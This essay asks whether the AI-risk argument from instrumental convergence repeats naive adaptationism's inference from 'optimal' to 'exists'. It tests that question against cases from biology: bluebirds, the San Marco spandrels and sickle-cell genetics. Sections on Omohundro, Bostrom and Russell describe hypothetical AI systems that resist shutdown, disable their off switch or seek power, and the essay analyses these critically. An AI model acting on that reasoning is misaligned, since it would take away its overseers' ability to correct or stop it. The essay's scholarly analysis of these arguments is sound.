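# Does the instrumental convergence argument repeat the mistakes of naive adaptationism?

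## The two arguments and how they might share a mistake

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, and that many different agents are therefore likely to pursue them. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. The thesis matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI because it seems to let them predict a system's behavior from very little information. Nobody knows what goals a future AI system will have, but if the thesis holds, the system will probably seek power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

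Adaptationism is an older position in biology. Adaptationists hold that natural selection alone explains most traits of organisms, or at least that it is the best place to start explaining them. A naive adaptationist works out which trait would be best for an animal and concludes that the animal has it. Biologists have argued about this reasoning most heatedly since 1979, when Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked it in print, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* traces the dispute to the nineteenth century.

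In both arguments, someone works out what would be best and concludes that it exists or will exist. No one seems to have published a long treatment of the comparison. Writers on AI risk tend to mention evolution in passing, often to point out how machines differ from animals, and the philosophers who analyzed adaptationism were writing about organisms.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. The transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), lays the reasoning out step by step.

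Whatever its goal and however engineers built it, a system that picks the actions most likely to accomplish that goal has a strong reason to improve itself once it is capable enough to change its own software or hardware, because an improvement made now helps for the rest of its existence. But a careless change might alter the goal, which would be very bad by the standard of the present goal, so the system also has a reason to make its goal explicit and guard it.

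Omohundro then brings in the expected utility theorem from economics. Roughly, an agent must act as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome), or else it can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never end up better off. A system that examines and rewrites itself would have an incentive to remove such faults, leaving something close to a rational agent with a stable goal. Omohundro concludes that such a system will resist being switched off, since a chess robot can't play chess when it is off. He also concludes that it will acquire more space, time, matter and free energy, since these help with almost every goal.

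Some years later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the self-protection step to a conditional: if a robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when switched off, then it "should" try to stay on. In the talk the verb was "will". The change turns a prediction about what the robot does into a claim about its best course of action.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording. Bostrom first argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including counting grains of sand or computing digits of pi. That would seem to make a very intelligent machine unpredictable, but convergence restores some predictability. Several instrumental values would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, which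 Bostrom takes to imply that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology, and resources.

Bostrom hedges more than his critics sometimes allow. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own. A software agent that can copy itself need not place much value on the survival of any one copy, and an agent with rivals of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return serves most people's goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

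The best-known version of the argument is in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016). A robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its own off switch, since it cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Russell says this drive for self-preservation is "a logical consequence" of having a purpose at all, and is neither innate nor built in by people. A slide from one of his lectures gives the argument in three lines, which go from "I must fetch the coffee" to "Therefore I must disable my off-switch".

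In a 2019 exchange on social media, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell turned the story into a small Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions move it between states and earn it rewards. Only coffee earns a reward. A human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If a delivered coffee is worth 1 and $p$ is the probability that the human intervenes before the coffee arrives, then leaving the human alone is worth $1-p$ on average, while pressing the button is worth 1. So the robot does best to press the button whenever $p$ is above zero. If pressing it carries a penalty $c$, the robot does best to press only if $p$ is greater than $c$.

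Russell's opponents were in effect arguing about $c$, and about which other buttons exist. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguard terms of this kind. The neuroscientist Tony Zador questioned whether attacking the human is optimal, since humans retaliate and an omnipotent robot could put a force field around its switch instead. Russell correctly answered that the button is the optimal solution to the problem as he had defined it. This establishes that self-protection needs no survival instinct, but it leaves open whether real systems will face problems of that shape, and whether a system trained on such a problem would learn to press the button. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that everyone in the exchange had missed the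 question they should have been debating. He thought they should have fixed an environment to stand for the real world, stated their beliefs about what objective the agent may have, and then asked how probable it is that seeking power is optimal (or, for someone worried about a different threat, that a system learns to seek power).

### Three claims inside one thesis

Bostrom's "implying" carries a lot of weight. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the sentence apart at that word and then adds a stronger claim, which arguments about human extinction or subjugation need. Stated for power in particular, the claims are these:

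- Goal Realization: power would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help him achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of it. That doesn't mean he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is about individual goals, while Goal Pursuit is about agents, who have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few do so at great expense to others, and almost nobody seeks control of the whole world.

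The example seriously weakens the bare inference from "useful" to "pursued". But the people in it refrain from robbery because of their other values, and Bostrom's pi-calculating machine has no other values. For an agent like that, the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit is much smaller, and even Catastrophic Goal Pursuit starts to look plausible if the agent is powerful enough. Thorstad shifts the burden of proof to those who predict catastrophe. They must now explain why the machines people actually build would care so little about everything else, and the usefulness of power cannot explain this.

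Proponents have given some of the same warnings. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on a website that explains ideas in AI alignment, explains that a strategy isn't convergent merely because it would help an agent reach its goals. A \$20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but a \$400 ticket would too, and it would leave more money for everything else. A strategy is convergent only if no alternative to it serves most goals better. The entry adds that a convergence claim is about the whole space of possible agents and doesn't forecast what will happen in any particular laboratory, since designers might deliberately build an exception. This version of the thesis is safer than Omohundro's claim about what AI systems "will" do, but anyone who wants a forecast has to add premises about which agents developers will produce.

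### Natural selection and optimality models

Organisms in a population differ from one another, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. Natural selection occurs when some heritable variants leave more offspring than others and so become more common. Over many generations, small changes can accumulate into something as intricate as an eye. Biologists call an organism's expected success at leaving offspring its fitness. Natural selection involves no foresight. In *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2001) points out that the "power of selection" refers to variation and selection together, because a mutation's usefulness, however great, doesn't make it more likely to arise.

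To get predictions out of this, biologists often use optimality models. An optimality model predicts a trait or behaviour by finding the option that scores best on a stated measure, given stated options and limits. The philosopher Rose Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, quotes the biologist Alan Grafen's more formal list of the parts: an "instrument", which is the thing that can vary; a "feasible set" of values it can take; and a "maximand", the quantity that indicates how good each value is. In symbols, with $F$ for the feasible set and $W$ for the measure, the model predicts

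$$x^* = \underset{x \in F}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; W(x).$$

The formula is only as good as the $F$ someone puts into it. Novick discusses the philosopher Tim Lewens's example of an imaginary animal that runs on its hind legs. Long hind legs make it faster and long forelimbs get in its way, so the best body has long hind legs and short forelimbs. But suppose the animal's development links the lengths, so that its limbs are either all long or all short. Selection may then leave the population with four long limbs. A modeller who allows all four combinations of limb lengths will wrongly predict short forelimbs, while one who allows only the two that can develop may predict the outcome correctly. The link between the limbs is a constraint, meaning anything other than selection that limits or biases which outcomes can arise. In AI, the term will cover the training method and the data.

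Novick thinks a modeller can't avoid the problem by leaving out every constraint, because no solution is optimal without constraints. Teleportation, for example, is not the optimal solution to an animal's problem of getting about. Zador makes the same type of objection to the coffee robot with his force field example, though he did not put it in biological terms. Both objections are that what counts as optimal depends on which options someone has allowed.

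The two arguments are close in form. Arbital writes the convergence claim with the same operator: for most goals $U$, the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected $U$ falls within some class $X$, such as the policies that gather resources. Policies take the place of traits, and the agent's goal takes the place of fitness. One large difference seems to have gone unmentioned in both literatures. A biologist has to choose a measure of fitness before getting any answer, and can choose the wrong one. The AI argument leaves the goal unspecified, and the claim is that most goals give the same answer. This makes the AI argument far more general, and harder to check against any single case, since a machine that does not seek power may have one of the unusual goals.

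### Three kinds of adaptationism

Critics and defenders of adaptationism talked past each other for years, and Godfrey-Smith's diagnosis is that the word covered three separate positions.

Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is powerful and ubiquitous, that few constraints limit the variation it works on, and that biologists can therefore largely predict and explain the outcome of evolution by attending to selection alone. Methodological adaptationism is the view that the best way to study an organism is to look for adaptation and good design. This advice could be sound even if the empirical claim were false, because a trait that departs from the predicted optimum is a clue that something besides selection was at work. Explanatory adaptationism is the view that the apparent design of organisms is the great question of biology and that selection is the answer. One can believe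 that and also believe that selection is rare. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that Richard Dawkins does: Dawkins could reply that the molecular changes in genes that selection explains are the ones that count, even if they were only 1% of the total.

None of the three implies another, and their differences are clearest when a prediction fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the empirical adaptationist typically replaces the model with another one based on selection. The methodological adaptationist may accept that selection had little influence on the trait.

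Novick disputes the classification and uses a dilemma to argue that only the explanatory kind exists. Suppose selection fully explains why one trait won out over the other available variants. If the adaptationist claims only that, any opponent can accept it, since it doesn't address why those variants were available and others were not. If the adaptationist goes further and says that selection has explained the trait without qualification, they are treating why the trait won out as the important question and the rest as background, which is explanatory adaptationism again. Novick applies the same dilemma to the methodological kind, arguing that a method for spotting adaptations is the best place to begin only for someone who already thinks adaptations are what to look for.

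This may well be right about what makes somebody an adaptationist. It matters less for the comparison with AI, because Novick grants that modest empirical and methodological claims survive under another name, and a prediction about machines needs one of those. The fairly obvious AI counterpart to the empirical position is that one can forecast how capable agents behave by working out what best serves their goals, and can mostly ignore how developers trained them. The methodological counterpart is to begin judging a new system by asking what a perfectly rational agent with its goals would do, and to look for danger there. A safety engineer could follow that advice while doubting the forecast. An explanatory counterpart is harder to find, and may not exist.

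The empirical versions of the two arguments might share the mistake of inferring that we will find something because it would be best, without considering what would have to produce it. This inference is not always illegitimate. Jonathan Birch's *Fitness maximization* quotes a 1992 textbook on the evolution of life histories whose models explicitly assume that selection maximizes some measure of fitness and that trade-offs limit the possible combinations of traits. Because these assumptions are stated, a reader can test them. The inference is naive when an observer treats a trait's usefulness as sufficient reason to believe that the trait exists.

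### A process that selects and an agent that plans

In the AI case optimization comes in at two places, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One place is training. Developers shape a modern AI model's behaviour with a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs score better on some set of tasks. Each adjustment depends on past scores, so the procedure has no more foresight than natural selection does, and it cannot reward a behaviour the model has never shown because that behaviour would help later. The other place is inside the finished system, if it is an agent that plans. Such an agent represents the future, compares courses of action it has never tried, and picks one for its expected results.

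Omohundro drew part of this contrast in 2008. He said that competition in nature or in a market removes only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas a self-improving machine would consider every weakness that could matter. He therefore expected machines to come closer to perfect rationality than animals do. This argument depends on the machine being able to examine and repair itself in that way.

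Arbital illustrates the difference with airline passengers. Everybody on a plane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere and saw that a ticket would get them there, not because they have an inborn urge to buy tickets. Similarly, a chess program usually protects its pawns without having a separate tendency to do so, and it will sacrifice one when that leads to checkmate. Natural selection, however, did give humans separate drives. People are curious even when the knowledge is of no use to them, because selection favoured curiosity long before anyone could calculate the value of a piece of information. A drive built in by selection or training can therefore persist where it is no longer useful, whereas a planner drops a means as soon as it stops serving the end.

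LeCun first replied to Russell that a robot which has delivered its coffee no longer has any reason to protect itself, so its owner can switch it off. He meant this as an objection, but the planning account predicts the same thing for a goal that is finished once the coffee arrives. Bostrom complicates this prediction with the example of an agent that is told to make 32 paperclips and might go on gathering resources to check, again and again, that there really are 32. LeCun and Zador's main point is that intelligence does not by itself generate a drive for domination, any more than horns do. That point concerns built-in drives, so it does not apply to an agent that arrives at self-protection by planning. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* distinguishes built-in drives from planning, and treats the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's evolutionary account of dangerous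 AI as separate from instrumental convergence, which does not appeal to natural selection.

The biologists' objections therefore apply differently to the two. Several concern a process without foresight: the right variant never arose, the trait was a by-product of another, or every path to the better design led through a worse one. These objections can naturally be extended to training, though how well they fit depends on details of the training method. They apply much less to planning. Biologists describe the last problem as a valley between two peaks of fitness, and Novick discusses a case in which a population crosses only because chance fluctuations carry part of it through. A planner can cross without such luck because it can accept a loss now in expectation of a later gain, as a chess program does when it gives up the pawn. Planners have different problems. The plan may never occur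 to the agent, may not be worth carrying out, or may conflict with other things the agent values, which was Thorstad's point about the bank.

The division is not clean, because training also produces the planner. Russell's example assumes a robot that already has a goal and can reason about its off switch, but in a real system training would have to produce both. An objection from biology can therefore fail to show any flaw in the robot's reasoning and still count against the assumption that training would produce a robot that reasons that way about that goal.

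## The bluebird experiment and the case against adaptationism

A small experiment that the biologist David Barash published in 1976 illustrates most of the objections that biologists have raised against adaptationism. Barash waited until a male mountain bluebird had left to look for food, placed a stuffed male near the nest, and counted how often the returning bird aggressively approached the dummy and his own mate. He did this three times at each of two nests, ten days apart, once before the female had laid her eggs and twice afterwards.

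On the first visit the males were very aggressive toward the dummy and somewhat less so toward their mates. Over the next two visits their aggression fell steadily toward the dummy and almost to zero toward their mates. Barash read this as a defence against cuckoldry, or raising another male's young. Before the female lays, a rival near the nest may father the brood, so a male benefits from attacking him and perhaps from replacing his mate. Once the eggs are in the nest, a rival can no longer father them.

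Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, thought a duller explanation was obvious. The male had seen this dummy before, so by the second visit he recognized it as a fake and left his mate alone. Barash's design could not separate the two explanations, because a male whose mate was further along in breeding had also seen the dummy more often. As a control, Gould and Lewontin suggested showing the dummy for the first time to a male whose mate had already laid. That male should be fairly calm if Barash was right, but as fierce as the others were on the first visit if the birds were only getting used to the dummy. Barash did not run this test, and two nests were too few to settle much.

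Eugene Morton and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1978, with some variations, on the closely related eastern bluebird. They hoped to confirm Barash's result but could not. No male approached his mate aggressively after inspecting the dummy, at any stage of nesting. The females were more violent than the males, and one flew off with the head of a stuffed female that the researchers had added. Because the males were never aggressive toward their mates, the repeat could not settle why that aggression had declined in Barash's birds. But it did count against the idea that male bluebirds in general respond to a rival by becoming aggressive toward their mates.

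Morton and colleagues instead suggested that spare females may be scarce among eastern bluebirds and plentiful among mountain bluebirds, so that only a mountain bluebird could easily replace a mate he lost by attacking her. They concluded that both studies fit evolutionary theory, "as we presume any careful study would." Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory is if careful study cannot make it fail. By "theory" they meant explaining each particular case by natural selection. They did not doubt that evolution had happened.

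### How one explanation fits both results

None of these biologists wrote the reasoning as a formula, but it makes a short one. Let $p$ be the probability that a rival has fathered the coming brood, and $r$ the probability that a male who drives off his mate finds another in time to breed. If a brood of his own is worth $B$, keeping his mate is worth $(1-p)B$ and replacing her is worth $rB$. He does best to drive her off when

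$$r > 1-p.$$

Before laying, with a rival beside the nest, $p$ may be high. If spare females are plentiful, $r$ is high too, and the male should attack his mate. After laying, a newly arrived rival can't have fathered the eggs, so $p$ is close to zero and the male almost never gains by attacking his mate. Barash saw this pattern. If spare females are scarce, $r$ is low and the male may not gain by attacking her at any stage, which fits what Morton and colleagues saw. So until somebody measures $r$, observing whether males attack their mates before laying hardly tests the theory.

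Gould and Lewontin are a little unfair here. In the passage they quote, Barash had stated an assumption that replacement females were available. Morton and colleagues proposed that this assumption did not hold for their species, rather than inventing a new factor to rescue the theory. A field biologist could check this by removing the female from a few nests of each species and timing how long the males take to find new mates. Morton and colleagues' mistake was to treat a conjecture about $r$ as enough to reconcile the two studies, when it was the next thing to test.

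### Where a trait begins and where it came from

Gould and Lewontin describe adaptationists as dividing an organism into traits and explaining each as the best design for some job. These traits may be only the observer's way of dividing up the organism. The human chin, for example, looks as if it might have a purpose, but it results from the interaction of two regions of growth in the jaw. People who treated it as a separate thing explained its origin in exactly the opposite way to the account biologists generally favoured by the 1970s. If a part turns out to be poor at its supposed job, the adaptationist can call it a compromise that serves the whole animal and still explain everything by selection.

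The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1983), in *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?*, conceded most of this. He agreed that it would be absurd to cut an organism into ever smaller pieces and look for the advantage of each one, but denied that the average evolutionist did so. He also argued that selection still shapes the chin indirectly, because it acts on both regions of growth. He proposed starting with single traits, which works for the beaks of Darwin's finches, and considering larger parts of the animal where that fails.

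A separate mistake is to take what a trait does now as the reason it arose. Gould and Lewontin illustrate this with St Mark's (San Marco) in Venice. Its central dome rests on rounded arches, and wherever two arches meet at a corner they leave a tapering triangular space, which they call a spandrel. Each spandrel holds a mosaic that fits its shape, with an evangelist in the wide upper part and, below him, a man representing a biblical river who pours water into the narrow end. According to Gould and Lewontin, anyone who puts a dome on round arches gets spandrels whether they want them or not, and the artists then made use of them. They compare a visitor who thinks the builders made the spandrels to hold these figures with Dr Pangloss, the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that noses exist to carry spectacles.

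Their animal example is *Tyrannosaurus*. A label in Boston's Museum of Science suggested that the dinosaur used its tiny front legs to help it get up from lying down. That may be true, but its ancestors had longer front legs, so biologists still need to explain why the legs shrank. They may have shrunk as a side effect of growth that enlarged the head and hind limbs. Biologists can test that idea with standard methods for studying how the sizes of body parts change together.

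In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1995) checked the architecture and found the example wrong. The curved triangles are properly called pendentives, and a dome on arches does not require them. Something has to fill each corner, but builders had long known how to use a squinch, a small arch set across the corner, instead. Dennett argues that the builders of San Marco chose pendentives because a smooth surface suits mosaics, and that the Venetians wanted the church largely to display them. The spandrels would then be there for the sake of the mosaics after all.

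That ruins the example but somewhat supports the principle. Dennett inferred the purpose of the pendentives from the other designs available to the builders and a historian's research into why Venice wanted the church, not from how well the evangelists fit them. This is the sort of evidence Gould and Lewontin say a claim about origins needs. Dennett also accepts that by-products exist, and endorses the biologist George Williams's rule against invoking adaptation to explain them. For example, a bird can groom its feathers with its beak, but the beak has its shape for more pressing reasons.

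### Good stories and their replacements

Gould and Lewontin complain that evolutionists often accept a story merely because it is plausible and consistent with natural selection, as Barash did. Dennett agrees that this happens and calls it laziness. He writes that some story about each trait must be true, but that thinking of one that fits the facts doesn't mean we have found the true one.

Even so, he doesn't think every such claim needs a test, since nobody seriously doubts that eyelids evolved to protect the eye. But an obvious explanation can leave good questions unanswered. Williams pointed out that a blink takes about 50 milliseconds and that blinking leaves us blind about 5% of the time, which we could avoid by blinking one eye at a time. He guessed that a mechanism for blinking both eyes together might be simpler and require fewer resources, and proposed that biologists find out.

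Dennett also argues that biologists rely on assumptions about what is best even when they think they don't. In 1975 Dan Fisher worked out from fossils that horseshoe crabs in the Jurassic period swam at 15 to 20 centimetres per second. His figure follows only if the animals swam at the best speed for their shape, though one of Gould's allies praised the work as sound anatomy that didn't need the idea of adaptation. Nobody can watch a Jurassic crab swim, so Fisher had to assume optimality instead. Forecasts about AI systems that don't exist yet depend on the same kind of premise. Fisher's is easier to trust because biologists can at least check it against living horseshoe crabs.

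In their most disputed charge, Gould and Lewontin question whether the failure of one adaptive explanation should always send biologists looking for another. Biologists once thought that the zigzag edges of some clamshells strengthened the shell. They later proposed that the edges kept out large particles, which Gould and Lewontin allow may be right. Sometimes biologists keep assuming adaptation without offering a new explanation. Two researchers who studied deep-sea animals in 1978 expected genetic variation to be related to environmental stability, found that it wasn't, and concluded that different groups of animals must have different adaptive strategies.

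Mayr replied that scientists in every field try another hypothesis when one fails. Researchers studying how birds navigate have investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell one after another, and nobody thinks that unscientific. He added that the habit has led to discoveries. William Harvey, for example, asked why veins have valves, and the question helped him discover the circulation of the blood.

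This is a good defence of persistence, but the comparison with navigation is weaker than it looks. Everyone already knew that birds find their way, so they had to have some means of doing it, but nobody knows in advance that a zigzag edge has a benefit. An investigator who keeps replacing one proposed benefit with another is assuming that the edge has one, which is the point in dispute.

Mayr made that assumption first because, he argued, we can show that selection would favour a feature but can probably never prove that the feature arose by chance. He concluded that an evolutionist should try to explain it by selection, and may tentatively attribute it to chance only after all such attempts have failed. But an inventive biologist can always think of another explanation by selection, so this condition may never be met. Chance is also only one of the alternatives. The idea that a dinosaur's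 arms shrank as a side effect of other growth yields predictions of its own, which a biologist could test before running out of possible uses for small arms. Mayr seems to accept this elsewhere in the article, where he lets the search end once someone shows that a feature is an incidental by-product.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Mayr among the biologists who accept methodological and explanatory adaptationism but reject the empirical kind. His defence supports only the methodological kind.

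### Alternatives that nobody tests

Few biologists claim that selection explains everything, and many thought that Gould and Lewontin were attacking a caricature. Gould and Lewontin had anticipated this objection. They complained that their colleagues admit alternatives to selection in principle but then confine them to cases too rare to matter. Their example is genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is. According to them, everyone grants that drift occurs but adds that it matters only in populations so small that they will probably die out.

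Dennett answers that the critics have no serious alternative. If they had one, he says, they could more persuasively compare the succession of adaptive explanations to the shifting stories of a compulsive liar. His answer has some force for legs, wings and behaviour, but it is wrong about molecules. According to the neutral theory, which Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968, selection plays little or no part in most of the variation in DNA and proteins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many empirical adaptationists now concede important parts of this. A critic can also challenge a single explanation without a whole rival programme, as in the bluebird case, where the alternative was that a bird can remember a dummy.

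### What an optimality model tests

The biologists Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models in 1990 as a way to test whether a biologist has understood an animal's situation, including its options, its limits, and what it gains or loses from each option. If the prediction fails, something in the biologist's account of that situation is wrong. On their view, the models are not meant to demonstrate that selection produces the best solution. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, by the philosopher Angela Potochnik (2008), quotes Seger and Stubblefield making much the same point in 1996. They wrote that real optimization studies rarely aim to find out how close an animal comes to the optimum.

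Potochnik distinguishes strong and weak uses of optimality models by how much the biologist claims. In the strong use, the biologist claims that selection is the only important influence on the trait, so even a small mismatch between prediction and observation is evidence against the claim. In the weak use, the biologist claims only to have correctly described selection's contribution, and some mismatch is tolerable because other influences may also affect the trait. She argues that most biologists intend the weak use or something weaker still, and that the criticism of adaptationism therefore does not undermine most optimality models.

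The reply succeeds, but someone who takes optimality for granted in order to test other assumptions can't then cite the model's success as independent proof that animals are optimal. A weak use may also tell us little about what will evolve. Suppose, in Potochnik's example, that running on two legs would serve kangaroos even better than hopping. A model could describe that advantage correctly, but kangaroos are very unlikely to make the change, because the intermediate forms would be less fit than kangaroos that hop. Genetics and development limit selection in other ways too. Forecasting what will exist, as believers in instrumental convergence usually want to do, requires something much closer to the strong use.

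### When revision is legitimate

Some revision is harmless and some makes a theory impossible to test, and the form of an optimality model explains why. Let $F$ again be the feasible set and $W$ the measure, and suppose a biologist observes some value $x_0$, say a certain wing length. They can always choose

$$W(x) = -(x-x_0)^2,$$

which is highest exactly at $x_0$, and the model then "predicts" what they saw. They could also shrink $F$ until $x_0$ is the only option left. No biologist would do anything so crude. But adding one cost or benefit after another until the prediction comes out right can amount to the same thing. A good fit is evidence only if something other than the trait itself restricts the choice of $F$ and $W$.

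Large albatrosses raise one chick every second year and do not start breeding until they are six to eight years old, which looks like a poor way to leave many offspring. Mayr reports the explanation that only the most experienced birds breed successfully in the stormy southern seas. This revises the simple expectation that selection favours breeding early and often, but ornithologists can check it independently by comparing the breeding success of young and old parents. The explanation would have failed if both had done equally well.

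A revised explanation is even more convincing if it correctly predicts something that wasn't used to build it. Unrelated fleas that live on the same kind of mammal or bird tend to evolve similar bristles and spines, apparently to cope with the host's hair or feathers. Mayr cites a specialist who says the link is so close that one can correctly infer some feature of the host from a glance at a new species of flea.

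Adaptive stories can also be false. Some sea turtles cross the Atlantic between their feeding grounds and the beaches where they lay eggs. One explanation was that the habit began when Africa and South America had just begun to separate and the crossing was short. Dennett liked this explanation but reports that it is now discredited, because the continents did not separate when the explanation requires.

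Revision becomes a way of avoiding tests when people change the options or the measure only after seeing the result, don't check the change against anything else, and can't name a finding that would make them consider a different kind of explanation. Morton and colleagues partly fit this description. Their suggestion about spare females was testable, but they presumed that any careful study would agree with the theory. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober later proposed a stricter procedure, which compares a model that includes only selection with models that include other influences.

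The charges, together with the point about options and measures, make a list of questions for anyone who argues from what would be best to what exists or will exist:

1. Is the trait a real unit, or has the observer separated it from a larger whole that develops and succeeds or fails together?
2. What process would produce the trait, and does the argument give any evidence of that process beyond the trait's usefulness?
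3. What evidence is there besides plausibility, and what observation would separate this explanation from a duller one that predicts the same thing?
4. If the prediction fails, what result would make its defenders give up this kind of explanation instead of producing another version of it?
5. Which alternatives has anyone tested, and which have people only mentioned?
6. Who chose the available options and the measure of what is best, and has anyone checked those choices independently of the result?

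## Sickle-cell anaemia and the constraints on selection

In the bluebird dispute, nobody had shown that selection shaped the males' behaviour at all. With sickle-cell anaemia, biologists have good evidence that selection is at work. They also know which trait is best where malaria is common, and many people already have it, but selection cannot spread it to everyone.

The disease comes from a single change in the gene for beta-globin, a part of the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Everyone inherits two copies of this gene, one from each parent. Here A stands for the ordinary version and S for the sickle version. People with two S copies have sickle-cell anaemia, and without treatment most of them die before they can have children. Carriers, who have one copy of each, are mostly healthy and have some protection against malaria.

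*Biochemical and immunological mechanisms by which sickle cell trait protects against malaria* reviews the evidence for this protection. In 1946 a British medical officer in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, reported that malaria parasites were less common in people whose blood cells sickled. A 1954 study in Uganda found the same, and that carriers had fewer parasites and less illness after experimental infection. Later studies had similar results.

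### Why carriers cannot take over

On average, half the children of two carriers are carriers themselves, a quarter have two A copies and no protection, and a quarter have the disease. Even if everyone in one generation were a carrier, only half of the next generation would be carriers.

To see where selection leads, let $q$ be the share of all copies of the gene that are S, and let $p = 1-q$ be the share that are A. Set the fitness of carriers at 1. Let $s$ be the fitness that people lose by having no protection, and $t$ the fitness they lose by having the disease. If people choose partners without regard to this gene, the population looks like this:

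| Copies | Share of births | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| AA | $p^2$ | $1-s$ |
| AS (carriers) | $2pq$ | $1$ |
| SS (disease) | $q^2$ | $1-t$ |

Now pick an A copy at random. The other copy in the same person is A with probability $p$ and S with probability $q$, so people with that A copy have an average fitness of $p(1-s)+q$, which equals $1-sp$. The same reasoning gives $1-tq$ for an S copy. S becomes more common as long as $tq$ is less than $sp$, and less common when $tq$ is greater. The frequency stops changing when the two are equal:

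$$tq = s(1-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{s}{s+t}.$$

While S is rare, nearly every copy is in a healthy carrier, and S spreads. As S becomes more common, a larger share of its copies are in people who have two.

Suppose that lacking protection lowers fitness by 15% and the disease lowers it by 90%, so that $s = 0.15$ and $t = 0.9$. Then $q$ settles at about 0.14. About 24% of babies are carriers, 2% have the disease, and the other 73% have no protection. Average fitness is about 0.87. It would be 0.85 if the S gene did not exist and 1 if everyone were a carrier, so selection achieves only a seventh of the possible gain.

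Real frequencies can be higher. *On the feasibility of malaria hypothesis* reports that in some African groups as many as 40% of people are carriers and 4% have the disease, which makes the gene's frequency 24%. With $t$ still at 0.9, the formula gives that frequency only if $s$ is about 0.28, nearly twice the illustrative value. Malaria may well be that harmful in the worst places, but someone would have to estimate $s$ separately to show it. The infection studies support the explanation better, because they do not depend on the gene's frequency.

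A third version of the gene, HbC, makes the result more surprising. According to Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith (2008), in *Adaptationism and the adaptive landscape*, people with two copies of HbC resist malaria without dangerous sickling, but people with one copy of HbC and one of A or S do badly, so HbC has stayed rare. Gonçalves, Gupta and Penman (2016), in *Sickle haemoglobin, haemoglobin C and malaria mortality feedbacks*, describe HbC more favourably: it offers substantial protection, and two copies cause a much milder disorder than sickle-cell anaemia, yet S came to dominate many malarial regions. They discuss the suggestion that carriers of S are better protected than carriers of HbC. On both accounts, the benefits of having two copies of HbC have little effect on its spread at first, because almost everyone who has a rare version of a gene has only one copy of it.

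### Other limits on selection

Biologists often picture evolution as movement on a landscape, where each position is a combination of traits and height represents fitness. Selection tends to move a population uphill, so the population can get stuck on a local peak, like Potochnik's hopping kangaroos. *Peaks and Valleys*, a chapter from a book on evolution, describes populations that stay on a low peak even though a higher one is nearby.

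A population's ancestry determines where on the landscape it starts. Sober (1996), in *Evolution and Optimality*, uses Gould's example of the panda, which handles bamboo with a spur of wrist bone because selection could only modify what its ancestors already had. Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith make the same point about malaria. The basic structure of the human immune system is hundreds of millions of years old, and one can imagine a different structure that would make malaria harmless. They add that parasites would have been evolving to get past that structure too.

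An animal's development also makes some variants easier to produce than others. In 1985, the biologist John Maynard Smith and colleagues defined a developmental constraint as a bias or limit on variation that results from how the developmental system works (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The imaginary animal whose four limbs must be all long or all short has such a constraint.

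Traits can also be linked because one gene affects several of them, or because genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to pass to offspring together. Sober describes a 1981 study of fruit flies in which females laid many eggs early in life and few later, or the reverse. None laid many at both ages, though that would be best.

Chance matters most in small populations. Sober compares two traits to two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and the other 70%. In ten tosses of each, the first coin lands heads more often only about 81% of the time, but over a thousand tosses it almost certainly will. *1LocusSim*, a paper on a teaching program for population genetics, shows the same effect with the sickle-cell gene. The simulated populations had 10,000 members, and the gene's frequency should have risen from 1% to 13%. When the disease reduced fitness by 10%, the frequency rose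 to 12.6% on average. When the disease reduced fitness by only 1%, and the carriers' advantage was proportionally smaller, the average over ten runs was 4.6%, with wide variation between runs.

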